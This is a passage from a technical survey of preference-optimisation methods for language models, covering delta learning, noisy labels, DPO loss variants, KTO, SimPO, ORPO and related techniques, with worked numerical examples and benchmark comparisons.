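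However, the models that wrote the pairs were weaker than the starting model only on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 and the starting model 31.2, so the trained model's rise to 42.6 could be ordinary learning from a model that is better at maths. The Llama result on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is better evidence that a model can improve by training on pairs from a model that is no better at the task. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 and the starting model 76.0, but the model trained on Llama's pairs reached 81.5.

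The team also proved a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler learner. A student sorts points into two classes by which side of a plane they fall on, and two imperfect teachers label every point. If the teachers agree on a point, the chosen and rejected labels are identical and nothing changes. If they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's label. Averaged over many points, the student moves in the direction θ_c − θ_r, where the unit vectors θ_c and θ_r describe the better and the worse teacher. With θ* for the true answer, and α_c and α_r for the cosines of the angles between each teacher and θ*,

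θ_c − θ_r = (α_c − α_r) θ* + (the better teacher's error − the worse teacher's error).

The first term points towards the truth whenever the supposedly better teacher is in fact better. The second could reinforce the student's mistakes, but this rarely happens because unrelated errors are almost perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student, provided training stops before the teachers' errors build up. Real language models learn from much the same text and probably share many errors, so the proof explains how delta learning can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

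### Where delta learning stops working

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale. Results improved as the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

The chosen responses also had to be about as good as the starting model's own, but making them better than that added little. Responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was far below that level, gave a smaller gain than expected from the size of the gap.

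Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and a model with 14 or 32 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. The team suspects that the model being trained learned to avoid rejected responses that were much better than its own. The chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training, a problem discussed in a later section.

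Safety is another weak point. The starting model scored 90.1 for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs lowered this to 79.1, and training on the best small-model pairs lowered it to 74.7. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so for this trait the size rule tended to mark the wrong response as better. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B version, and training on its pairs still lowered the score to 82.0. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, rarely lead to responses that differ usefully in safety. The trained models refused plainly unsafe requests about as often as before.

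Most of this evidence comes from DPO on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the tests covered only English. The safety results are reason enough to check any trait that matters before adopting the size rule.

### How Olmo 3 built its pairs

Olmo 3 applied delta learning at a larger scale. For the Think version, which reasons at length before answering, the Olmo team first tried more SFT on reasoning written by Qwen 3 32B, but this made the model worse. They then built 200,000 preference pairs, using the same kind of responses as the chosen ones and responses from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B as the rejected ones. Training on these pairs improved results on a wide range of benchmarks.

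For the Instruct version, they also wanted pairs from a model judge. They first updated the recipe from OLMo 2, their previous model, by replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using a newer set of models to generate the responses. The table shows the average over nine benchmarks and, separately, the score on AlpacaEval 2, the only one of the nine that tests open-ended conversation.

| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 |
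|---|---|---|
| None (an SFT model in development) | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| Better judge and newer writers | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak writers always included | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B, without a judge | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen pairs combined | 60.4 | 49.8 |

The upgrade greatly improved conversation but lowered the scores for knowledge, reasoning and following precise instructions, so there was no gain on average. The team attributed this to nearly all the new models being good, which made a typical rejected response almost as good as the chosen one. To widen the gap, the team made sure that every set of responses included some from weak models, and used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one instead of a random lower-scoring one. Together, these changes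 raised the average by two points.

Combining the judged pairs with the Qwen pairs worked better than using either alone. About two-thirds of the improvement over the Qwen pairs came from one reasoning test, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The case for combining the two sources would be stronger if the gain were spread more evenly across tests.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) supports choosing pairs with a large gap between the two responses, at least for DPO. Random pairs raised a model's average on four tests by 4.6 points. Pairing the best response with the worst raised it by 11.1, and pairing a large Qwen model with a small one raised it by 13.7. Most of the last two gains came from AlpacaEval 2. The Qwen pairs did worst when the same data was used to train a reward model. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the gains were 27.8 points with random pairs, 31.8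 with best against worst and 10.0 with the Qwen pairs. A reward model has to rank many kinds of response, and pairs from the same two models probably give it too narrow a set of examples. A team that plans to use its data for both purposes should not rely on the size rule alone.

### What to filter out

The Olmo team filtered only the chosen responses, because a bad rejected response can make the contrast more useful. They removed chosen responses in which a model claimed to be another developer's product, as well as responses to requests that Olmo could not fulfil, such as generating an image.

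When conversations had several turns, the two in each pair differed only in the last turn. If earlier turns had differed too, one conversation might have started better but ended worse, making it unclear which to prefer. The team also limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses in the chat data. Some developers also discard pairs whose responses are too similar. Later sections explain the reasons for both filters.

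### Disagreement and wrong labels

Judges can disagree without anyone making a mistake, and the Bradley-Terry model allows for this. A label is wrong when it records the opposite of the judgement it should, for example because an annotator misread an answer.

Random labelling errors weaken a preference but do not reverse it, as long as they flip fewer than half the labels. Suppose the true score gap for a pair is 2, so judges prefer the better response 88% of the time. If errors flip 10% of the labels, the recorded rate falls to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.80, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4. If they flip 30%, the implied gap falls to 0.6.

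This calculation assumes enough data for the errors to average out. A real dataset usually contains each pair once, and a model trained on it for several passes can memorise the errors. *ROPO* (2024) found signs of this. With 20% or 40% of the labels flipped, DPO generally did worse after the second and third passes over the data than after the first.

Several experiments have measured the damage from wrong labels by flipping some on purpose. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used a reward model to compare the outputs of a DPO model trained on partly flipped labels with those of one trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% would mean no harm. The model trained on flipped labels had a win rate of 45.9% when 10% of the labels were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), flipping 40%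 of the labels lowered DPO's win rate over the SFT model by 16 to 19 points in four comparisons, though DPO still won more than half the time. The effect was milder in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), where DPO's win rate on a planning task fell from 83.0% to 79.6% as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

### A loss that allows for errors

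Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects for random flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

L_robust = [(1 − ε) × L_DPO(y_w, y_l) − ε × L_DPO(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε),

where ε is the share of wrong labels and L_DPO(y_l, y_w) is the ordinary loss with the two responses swapped. The subtraction cancels, on average, what the flipped labels contribute.

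In the worked pair from the previous section, β times the margin equals 1, so the ordinary loss is 0.313 with the correct label and 1.313 with the labels swapped. With ε = 0.1, the robust loss is 0.188 if the label is right and 1.438 if it is wrong. Since the label is right 90% of the time, the average robust loss is 0.9 × 0.188 + 0.1 × 1.438 = 0.313, which is exactly the ordinary loss with a correct label.

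As a side effect, the correction makes training keep pushing the two responses apart, however large the margin becomes. This is because differentiating the robust loss gives the ordinary fading weight plus a constant, ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 here. The developer also has to estimate ε. The guide suggests that 0.05 to 0.2 covers most human annotation, and at 0.5 the formula breaks down because the labels carry no information.

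Results in practice are mixed. *CompassDPO* (2026) found that Robust DPO slowed the damage on safety data but still performed noticeably worse at high error rates, and *ROPO* found no reliable benefit. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), gives less weight to pairs with an unusually high loss and has held up better. In one comparison in *Unbiased Alignment*, Dr. DPO's win rate fell from 88.2% to 81.6% when 40% of the labels were wrong, while DPO's fell from 85.4% to 69.8%. The reliability-weighted loss did better still in its own paper, with win rates of 53% to 55% against DPO on clean labels. Nearly all these comparisons come from papers that propose a new loss, so their rankings deserve some caution.

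The tests also flip labels at random, while real judges tend to repeat the same mistakes. If a judge consistently favours long or flattering answers, Robust DPO cannot remove the resulting bias at any value of ε.

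## Changing the shape of the loss

The DPO loss is one curve applied to β times the margin. Other possible curves differ mainly in how they treat a pair that the model has already learned to order correctly.

### One family of losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that several offline methods share the form

L = average of f(β × margin),

and differ only in the function f. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses a squared loss, and SLiC uses a hinge, which falls in a straight line and then stays at zero. The table writes z for β × margin and gives the loss on one pair at β = 0.1.

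| Method | f(z) | Margin 0 | Margin 10 | Margin 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^−z) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training responds to the slope of the curve, so only the changes along each row matter. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always pushes the two responses further apart, though more and more weakly. IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1/β, which is 10 here, and beyond that training pulls the responses back together. The hinge loss is flat from 10 onwards, so a pair that has reached this margin no longer contributes to the updates, although updates from other pairs can still change its margin.

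The curves come from the older statistical problem of sorting items into two classes. A loss that counts the pairs the model puts in the wrong order gives training no direction, because the count doesn't change when the weights move slightly. Statisticians therefore replace the count with a curve that has a usable slope. Tang and colleagues borrowed three more such curves, including the exponential loss e^−z, and require f to slope downwards at zero so that the first update favours the chosen response.

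They also proved that the policy with the lowest loss is the one RLHF would reach with a reward model fitted using the same f. As with DPO, this result applies to the exact minimum, which training may not find.

### The original SLiC-HF

The hinge in the table is a simplified version of SLiC-HF. Zhao and colleagues used the log-probabilities themselves, without a reference model, and added a term for imitation:

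max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_ref|x).

Here y_ref is either a demonstration from the SFT data or the best-ranked of several samples from the SFT model, and λ is the weight on the term that trains the model to imitate y_ref. This term replaces the reference model, so training doesn't require a second copy of the model in memory.

One version of the loss can reach zero on a pair while the other is still positive. In the worked pair from the section on DPO, the chosen response starts at a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one at −110, and both end at −118. The margin is 10, so the hinge in the table has reached zero at β = 0.1. With δ = 1, as in the original experiments, the first term of SLiC-HF has only fallen from 11 to 1. It reaches zero only when the chosen response is at least 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one.

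Human raters preferred summaries from a 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model to those from Stiennon and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66% of the time. The SLiC-HF summaries were longer (37 words on average, against 33), and the two models performed similarly after adjusting for length.

### When one response always wins

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduces IPO to fix a weakness in DPO. Suppose every judge prefers response A to response B. In the Bradley-Terry model, a win probability of 100% requires an infinite gap between the scores. The DPO loss therefore has no minimum at any finite gap, and the optimal policy gives B a probability of zero. This holds for every value of β, even though β is meant to keep the policy near the reference model.

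People are rarely unanimous, but small datasets often make them look so. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen judges will all pick A 51% of the time. With one label per pair, every recorded preference is unanimous. DPO can then overfit by learning accidents of the recorded choices rather than what people generally prefer.

In theory, the same infinite gap arises with a reward model. Azar and colleagues argue that it affects RLHF less in practice because developers regularise reward models, which makes them underfit and keeps their scores finite. The KL penalty can then still restrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

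IPO changes what training maximises. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the average log-odds of winning, log(p/(1 − p)), minus the KL penalty. On this scale, raising a win probability from 99% to 99.33% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. IPO maximises the win probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always counts. The loss for a pair becomes

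(margin − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ is the weight on the KL penalty. This matches the squared loss in the table if β = 2τ, apart from a constant factor. Some software calls τ "beta", in which case a setting of 0.1 gives a target margin of 5 instead of 10.

The difference is easiest to see for a single pair that many people have judged. These margins give the lowest loss at β = 0.1, assuming the policy can set the margin freely.

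| Share who prefer A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 9.8 |
| 100% | infinite | 10.0 |

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a policy with only three possible responses, A, B and C. The data contained each pair once, with A preferred to B and C, and B preferred to C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved nearly all the probability to A at every regularisation strength τ they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

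These experiments did not use a language model, and a real DPO run usually ends after a few passes over the data, long before the margins approach infinity. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early also limits overfitting. The argument is good evidence that β alone cannot restrain DPO, but it doesn't show that a typical run overfits badly.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's loss limits the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, but not how far each response moves from the reference model. Suppose the target margin is 10. If the chosen response's log-ratio is −20 and the rejected one's is −30, the loss is zero, even though the chosen response has become about 500 million times less likely than it was under the reference model.

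### How much the shape matters

Near the start of training, smooth losses behave much alike. For small values of z,

f(z) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) z + ½ f″(0) z².

The term in z widens the margin, and the term in z² limits it. Tang and colleagues showed that the two terms together are equivalent to the squared loss with β multiplied by f″(0)/|f′(0)|. For DPO the multiplier is ½, so DPO at β = 0.1 initially behaves like IPO at β = 0.05. DPO should therefore need a larger β than IPO to limit the margin equally.

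This restraint differs from a KL penalty because it acts on the responses in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence depends on the responses the policy now produces. A policy can therefore keep its margins small on the dataset while its own outputs drift. Tang and colleagues tracked both quantities on a summarisation task and found that the two moved together at large values of β, but much less closely at small ones.

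The team then compared six losses in a controlled test. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human comparisons of summaries and treated its judgements as the truth. After relabelling the dataset with this model, they trained much smaller policies on the new labels, using each loss with many values of β. They measured win rates every 2,000 steps, up to 20,000.

With every loss, the win rate rose as the policy moved away from its starting point, then fell. This is over-optimisation, where the training loss keeps improving after real quality has begun to decline. The peaks were about equally high and came at similar KL divergences, but the best β differed. It was about 1 for the squared loss and its truncated version and about 10 for most of the others, as the theory predicts.

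A second test used the original human labels for training and PaLM 2, a Google model, as the judge. All six losses again reached similar peaks, this time at a β between 0.1 and 1. Both tests used small models on a single task, so they cannot rule out larger differences elsewhere, but the results suggest that a team should tune β before trying a new curve.

Over-optimisation appeared with every shape of loss, so a remedy may have to involve something other than the shape. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several policies on separate parts of the data and combine them cautiously, favouring responses on which the policies agree.

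### A loss proposed by a language model

People had chosen all these curves by hand. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) automated the search. They gave GPT-4 the code and MT-Bench scores for several known losses and asked it to write a new one. If the code passed a basic check, they used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 7,000 pairs, which took half an hour on eight processors. They then gave GPT-4 the model's MT-Bench score and asked for another loss.

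They tested about 100 losses in this way. GPT-4 sometimes misread the feedback. In one run, its first proposal, DPO with a small fixed margin, scored 7.71, and GPT-4 wrongly concluded that this had beaten the hinge and IPO losses, which had scored 7.88 and 7.84.

The loss that the team singled out, DiscoPOP, blends the logistic and exponential losses:

f(z) = (1 − w) × log(1 + e^−z) + w × e^−z, with w = σ(z/0.05).

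The weight w shifts the loss from logistic at negative margins to exponential at positive ones. At β = 0.05, the value used throughout the search, w is σ(margin), so the shift happens within a few units of zero.

The switch makes the loss curve non-convex. As the margin increases, the loss falls to 0.786 at a margin of −2.37, rises to 0.878 at 1.44 and then falls again. Every pair starts at a margin of 0, where the loss is rising, so gradient descent lowers the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. This violates Tang and colleagues' requirement that the curve slope downwards at zero.

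Training still worked at β = 0.05, and it isn't clear why. Lu and colleagues suggest that the hump may catch ambiguous pairs. When they trained on film reviews, 1.35% of the pairs lay on the rising stretch, and the two reviews in these pairs differed in sentiment by an average of 0.98 points, compared with 3.90 in other pairs. The hump may also trap the whole model. At β = 0.01, the trained model wrote mostly negative reviews, although the preferred reviews in the data were positive. Training collapsed when β was 2.5 or higher.

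### Is DiscoPOP better than DPO?

On AlpacaEval 2, DiscoPOP won 13.21% of comparisons with GPT-4, with a standard error of 1.02, and DPO won 11.23%, with a standard error of 0.97. The difference is 1.98 points. If the two errors are independent, its standard error is

√(1.02² + 0.97²) = 1.41,

so the difference is 1.4 standard errors from zero. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 4.7 points.

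Both models answered the same prompts, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the evidence somewhat stronger. With a correlation of 0.5, the difference would be 2.0 standard errors, about the conventional threshold for significance. DiscoPOP's lead is also clearer in the length-adjusted score, at 14.78 (± 0.67) against 12.81 (± 0.66).

But these errors don't include the variation between training runs, which seems to be large. Lu and colleagues also tested the official DPO model whose recipe they had followed. It scored 11.99 without the length adjustment and 14.73 with it, almost the same as DiscoPOP. On summarisation, DiscoPOP did slightly worse than DPO, winning 87.6% of comparisons with the human-preferred summaries, while DPO won 88.3%.

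Another problem is that the team picked DiscoPOP after seeing how seven finalists performed on several tests, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. DiscoPOP may be a real improvement, but showing this would take repeated training runs with both losses.

### Giving some pairs more weight

Another finalist, PADLL, scored 14.07% on AlpacaEval 2, higher than DiscoPOP. It multiplies the DPO loss by 0.9 if the margin is positive and by 0.45 if it is negative, so the multiplier is half as large for pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly.

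Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-DPO*, change the weights in a more elaborate way. They multiply each pair's loss by two factors:

- quality weight = σ(0.7 × [chosen score − rejected score]), using scores from a judge;
- performance weight = [1 − σ(s − t)]³, where s is β times the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, and t is a target.

A pair with equal scores gets a quality weight of 0.50, and a gap of 3 points raises this to 0.89. The performance weight varies far more, from 0.73 when σ(s − t) is 0.1 to 0.001 when it is 0.9, so pairs the model already handles well have little effect on training. The method also divides log-probabilities by response length and adds a small imitation term when a highly rated chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model.

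Peng and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Uni-DPO achieved a win rate of 23.9%, against 15.9% for DPO. Removing the quality weight lowered the win rate to 22.8%, and removing the performance weight lowered it to 21.4%, so most of the eight-point gain must depend on something else. Without the length adjustment, the win rate fell to 2.7%, though settings tuned for the full method may have exaggerated the drop.

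The quality weight mattered more on AlpacaEval 2, where removing it cut the length-adjusted win rate from 23.8% to 19.7%. On eight maths tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.8 with Uni-DPO and 51.6 with DPO. Other methods that adjust the loss for each pair or during training have produced smaller gains. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), setting a separate target margin for each pair raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 40.7 to 42.0, and adjusting β during training raised it to 42.9.

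Uni-DPO and PADLL treat badly fitted pairs in opposite ways. Either choice can be reasonable, because a pair that the model keeps ordering wrongly may be difficult but worth learning, or it may be mislabelled. PADLL gives such pairs less weight, as does Dr. DPO, the loss for noisy labels from the previous section. Uni-DPO gives them more weight and relies on the judge's scores to identify doubtful labels. This works if the judge has low confidence when it is wrong. If the same judge supplied the label and was wrong with high confidence, both the judge's scores and the poor fit increase the pair's weight.

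## Training without pairs or without a reference model

Every loss in the previous section needs preference pairs, and most also need a reference model. Either can be hard to provide. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chat app rate single responses, so their feedback doesn't come in pairs. A reference copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 70 to 140 GB of memory, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. Some methods drop one of these requirements or the separate SFT stage, and others use ranked lists or numerical scores.

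### KTO: good and bad responses without pairs

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) needs only single responses, each marked good or bad. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In their account, people compare an outcome with a reference point, respond less and less to each further gain or loss, and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

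Write r for a response's log-ratio and z₀ for a baseline. The value of a response is

- λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is good;
- λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is bad.

The loss is the average of λ − value, where λ is λ_D for good responses and λ_U for bad ones. In the worked pair from the section on DPO, the chosen response had a log-ratio of 2 and the rejected one −8. With β = 0.1, a baseline of 1 and both weights at 1, the chosen response has a value of 0.52 and the rejected one 0.71, both up from 0.50 at the start of training.

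The curve is steepest at the baseline and flattens in both directions. A good response whose log-ratio is 50 below the baseline gets only about 3% of the weight of one at the baseline, whereas DPO gives almost full weight to a pair with a margin of −50. KTO therefore gives little weight to the examples that the model fits worst. Like PADLL and Dr. DPO, it risks down-weighting difficult examples along with mislabelled ones.

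KTO also handles disagreement differently from DPO. Suppose 60% of people mark a response good and 40% mark it bad. With equal weights, the response's average value under KTO is 0.4 + 0.2 × σ(β(r − z₀)), which keeps rising with r. Training therefore keeps pushing towards the majority's label, whether the majority is 60% or 99%. Under DPO, the best margin depends on the size of the majority.

### The baseline and the weights

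In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. If training makes a good response more likely only by changing the policy indiscriminately, z₀ rises too and the value does not improve. Computing z₀ exactly would require fresh samples from the policy, so Ethayarajh and colleagues approximate it. They match each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched examples and replace a negative average with zero. Training treats the result as a constant. When KTO follows SFT on the same good responses, the estimate soon approaches zero, and developers can skip computing it.

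The weights correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. With n_D good responses and n_U bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping

(λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U)

between 1 and 1.5. For 1,000 good responses and 10,000 bad ones, λ_U could be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. Developers who care most about preventing bad outputs, such as toxic ones, may want a ratio below 1.

### The original evidence for KTO

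The team trained Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the DPO-trained models tended to ramble. KTO also outperformed DPO on the 7-billion-parameter Llama after the team discarded 90% of the good responses and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate.

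These examples still came from preference pairs. As a closer test of unpaired data, the team trained Mistral 7B on a dataset of human-written conversations and kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a DPO model trained on the full pairs. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of nearly 4 points either way, so the result shows that KTO can match DPO with less data but doesn't establish that KTO is better.

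The largest gap between KTO and DPO came from training Zephyr's SFT model on UltraFeedback. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was 53.5% with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. But KTO was sensitive to its settings. On BIG-Bench Hard it scored 52.6 with equal weights but only 30.5 with λ_D halved, well below DPO's 44.1. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for data that is naturally binary or unbalanced, and DPO for pairs with little noise and few contradictions.

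### Code that passes or fails its tests

Software tests label each output as pass or fail, the kind of label KTO needs. KTO can use a model's attempts at a problem even if they all fail, whereas DPO cannot, because there is no passing attempt to pair with a failing one.

*Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with KTO on three small coding models and extended KTO to individual functions within a program. A stronger model rewrote each correct solution as several functions and wrote tests for them. The model being trained then made eight attempts to fill in the empty functions. Each attempt received one label for the whole program and one for each testable function, so training could penalise a faulty function without penalising the correct ones around it. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on two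 difficult benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | Before | DPO | KTO | Function-level KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, BigCodeBench Hard | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 1.5B, LiveCodeBench | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 3B, BigCodeBench Hard | 10.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 3B, LiveCodeBench | 10.0 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, BigCodeBench Hard | 10.8 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
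| DeepSeek 6.7B, LiveCodeBench | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 |

Plain KTO and DPO performed about equally well, and neither was consistently better on easier tests. The function labels helped slightly. The paper reports a relative gain of 11.3% over KTO for the 3-billion-parameter model on BigCodeBench Hard, or two more of the benchmark's 148 problems solved. There were gains with all three random seeds.

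The labels seem sound. When the team replaced the functions that had failed their tests with correct versions, 74.9% of the failing programs passed. Replacing randomly chosen functions fixed only 32.9%. A language model was a poor substitute for the tests, because its judgements differed from the test results on almost half of the functions that had passed.

### SimPO: no reference model

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) still needs pairs but scores a response using only the policy. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define the score as β times the average log-probability per token:

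score(y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y|x),

where |y| is the number of tokens. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(score(y_w) − score(y_l) − γ).

The target margin γ is the amount by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Typical settings are 2 to 2.5 for β and 0.5 to 1.5 for γ.

Consider a pair in which the chosen response is twice as long as the rejected one, with β = 2 and γ = 1.

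| Response | Tokens | Log-probability | Average per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 200 | −120 | −0.60 | −1.2 |
| Rejected | 100 | −70 | −0.70 | −1.4 |

The chosen response has the higher score, even though its total log-probability is 50 lower. The score gap of 0.2 is below the target, so the loss is 1.17. If training moves the averages to −0.50 and −1.10, the gap becomes 1.2 and the loss falls to 0.60. As in DPO, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

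Dividing by length is essential because, without it, training would have to overcome the 50-point deficit by inflating the probability of long responses. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, a Mistral 7B model produced long, repetitive text, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Keeping the division but setting γ to zero lowered it to 16.8%. Raising γ kept improving the model's ranking of unseen pairs, but past a certain point the model's own answers got worse.

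As discussed earlier, a policy trained with DPO may still favour the rejected response after the loss has fallen. SimPO also addresses this weakness. Meng and colleagues found that in nearly half of the training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ordered correctly, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability. SimPO trains on this average directly.

### What limits drift in SimPO

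The SimPO loss does not include the starting model. In the example above, averages of −0.90 and −1.50 would give the same loss of 0.60, even though the chosen response's log-probability would have fallen from −120 to −180. DPO has a similar weakness, but it measures the gap relative to the reference model.

The remaining limits on drift come mostly from how developers train. Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, varied prompts and large models' tendency to keep what they already know. A larger β also reduced drift in their tests, though less than in DPO. They measured a fairly small KL divergence and saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers get worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* likewise rates SimPO as potentially less stable than DPO when training is aggressive.

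On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SimPO cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. An offline dataset never changes, so a team using DPO can also save memory by computing the reference log-probabilities once, storing them and unloading the reference model before training, which weakens the memory argument for SimPO. SimPO is more attractive when the starting model is weak and there is little reason to stay near it.

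### ORPO: SFT and preferences in one stage

SFT on good responses can also make bad ones more likely, because the two share a topic, a format and many phrases. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model on only the chosen responses from a dialogue dataset, and the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose as well.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a penalty to SFT to counter this. Let p be a response's average probability per token, computed as e to the power of its average log-probability. Its odds are p / (1 − p), and the loss is

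L_SFT(y_w) − λ × log σ(log[odds(y_w) / odds(y_l)]).

For the pair in the SimPO example, p is 0.549 for the chosen response and 0.497 for the rejected one. The odds are 1.22 and 0.99, so the logarithm of their ratio is 0.21. The SFT loss is 0.60 and the preference term is 0.59, but with λ = 0.1 the preference term adds only 0.06 to the total loss.

The SFT term tends to raise the rejected response's probability wherever that response resembles the chosen one, while the odds-ratio term lowers it. In the example, the odds-ratio term directly pushes down the rejected response's average log-probability about 9% as strongly as the SFT term pushes up the chosen response's. Whether the rejected response becomes less likely therefore depends on λ and on how similar the two responses are. The probability of rejected responses fell in the training run that Hong and colleagues plotted, but that run used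 λ = 1, while their main models used 0.1 to 0.25.

The odds-ratio gradient also contains the factor 1 / (1 − p), which is 1.1 when p is 0.1 and 10 when p is 0.9. Training thus pushes hardest against rejected responses that the model finds very likely. (The paper says that this factor amplifies the gradient when the probability is low, which is the wrong way round.)

ORPO keeps one model in memory and runs it twice per pair, once for each response. DPO needs four passes unless the reference model's log-probabilities are already stored. A Mistral 7B model trained only with ORPO on UltraFeedback scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, while Zephyr, which had separate SFT and DPO stages, scored 11.0%. The standard errors are about 1 point each, so Hong and colleagues roughly matched Zephyr with a simpler procedure. ORPO may work better when it starts from an SFT model instead of a pretrained one, as Meng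 and colleagues got better results that way.

### CPO and APO

CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) removes the reference model by assuming that it gives every response the same probability, so that its terms cancel. It then adds an SFT term on the chosen response. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) designed it for translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, using about 22,000 source sentences, each with a better and a worse translation. On translation from English, a 13-billion-parameter model's score from an automatic judge rose from 82.7 to 85.7 with CPO, but fell to 82.1 with DPO. The same judge's scores had partly determined which translations were preferred in the training data, but bilingual raters also favoured the CPO model on Chinese-to-English, by 5.16 to 4.86 out of 6. Adding the SFT term to DPO also helped considerably, so removing the reference model cannot explain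 all of the gain. CPO doesn't adjust for length, which matters little when both responses translate the same sentence. In chat, Meng and colleagues found that CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's.

APO (anchored preference optimisation) keeps both the pairs and the reference model, but lets developers choose which way the chosen response should move. With r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, its two losses are

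- APO-zero: −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l), which raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's;
- APO-down: σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l), which lowers both, and the rejected one more.

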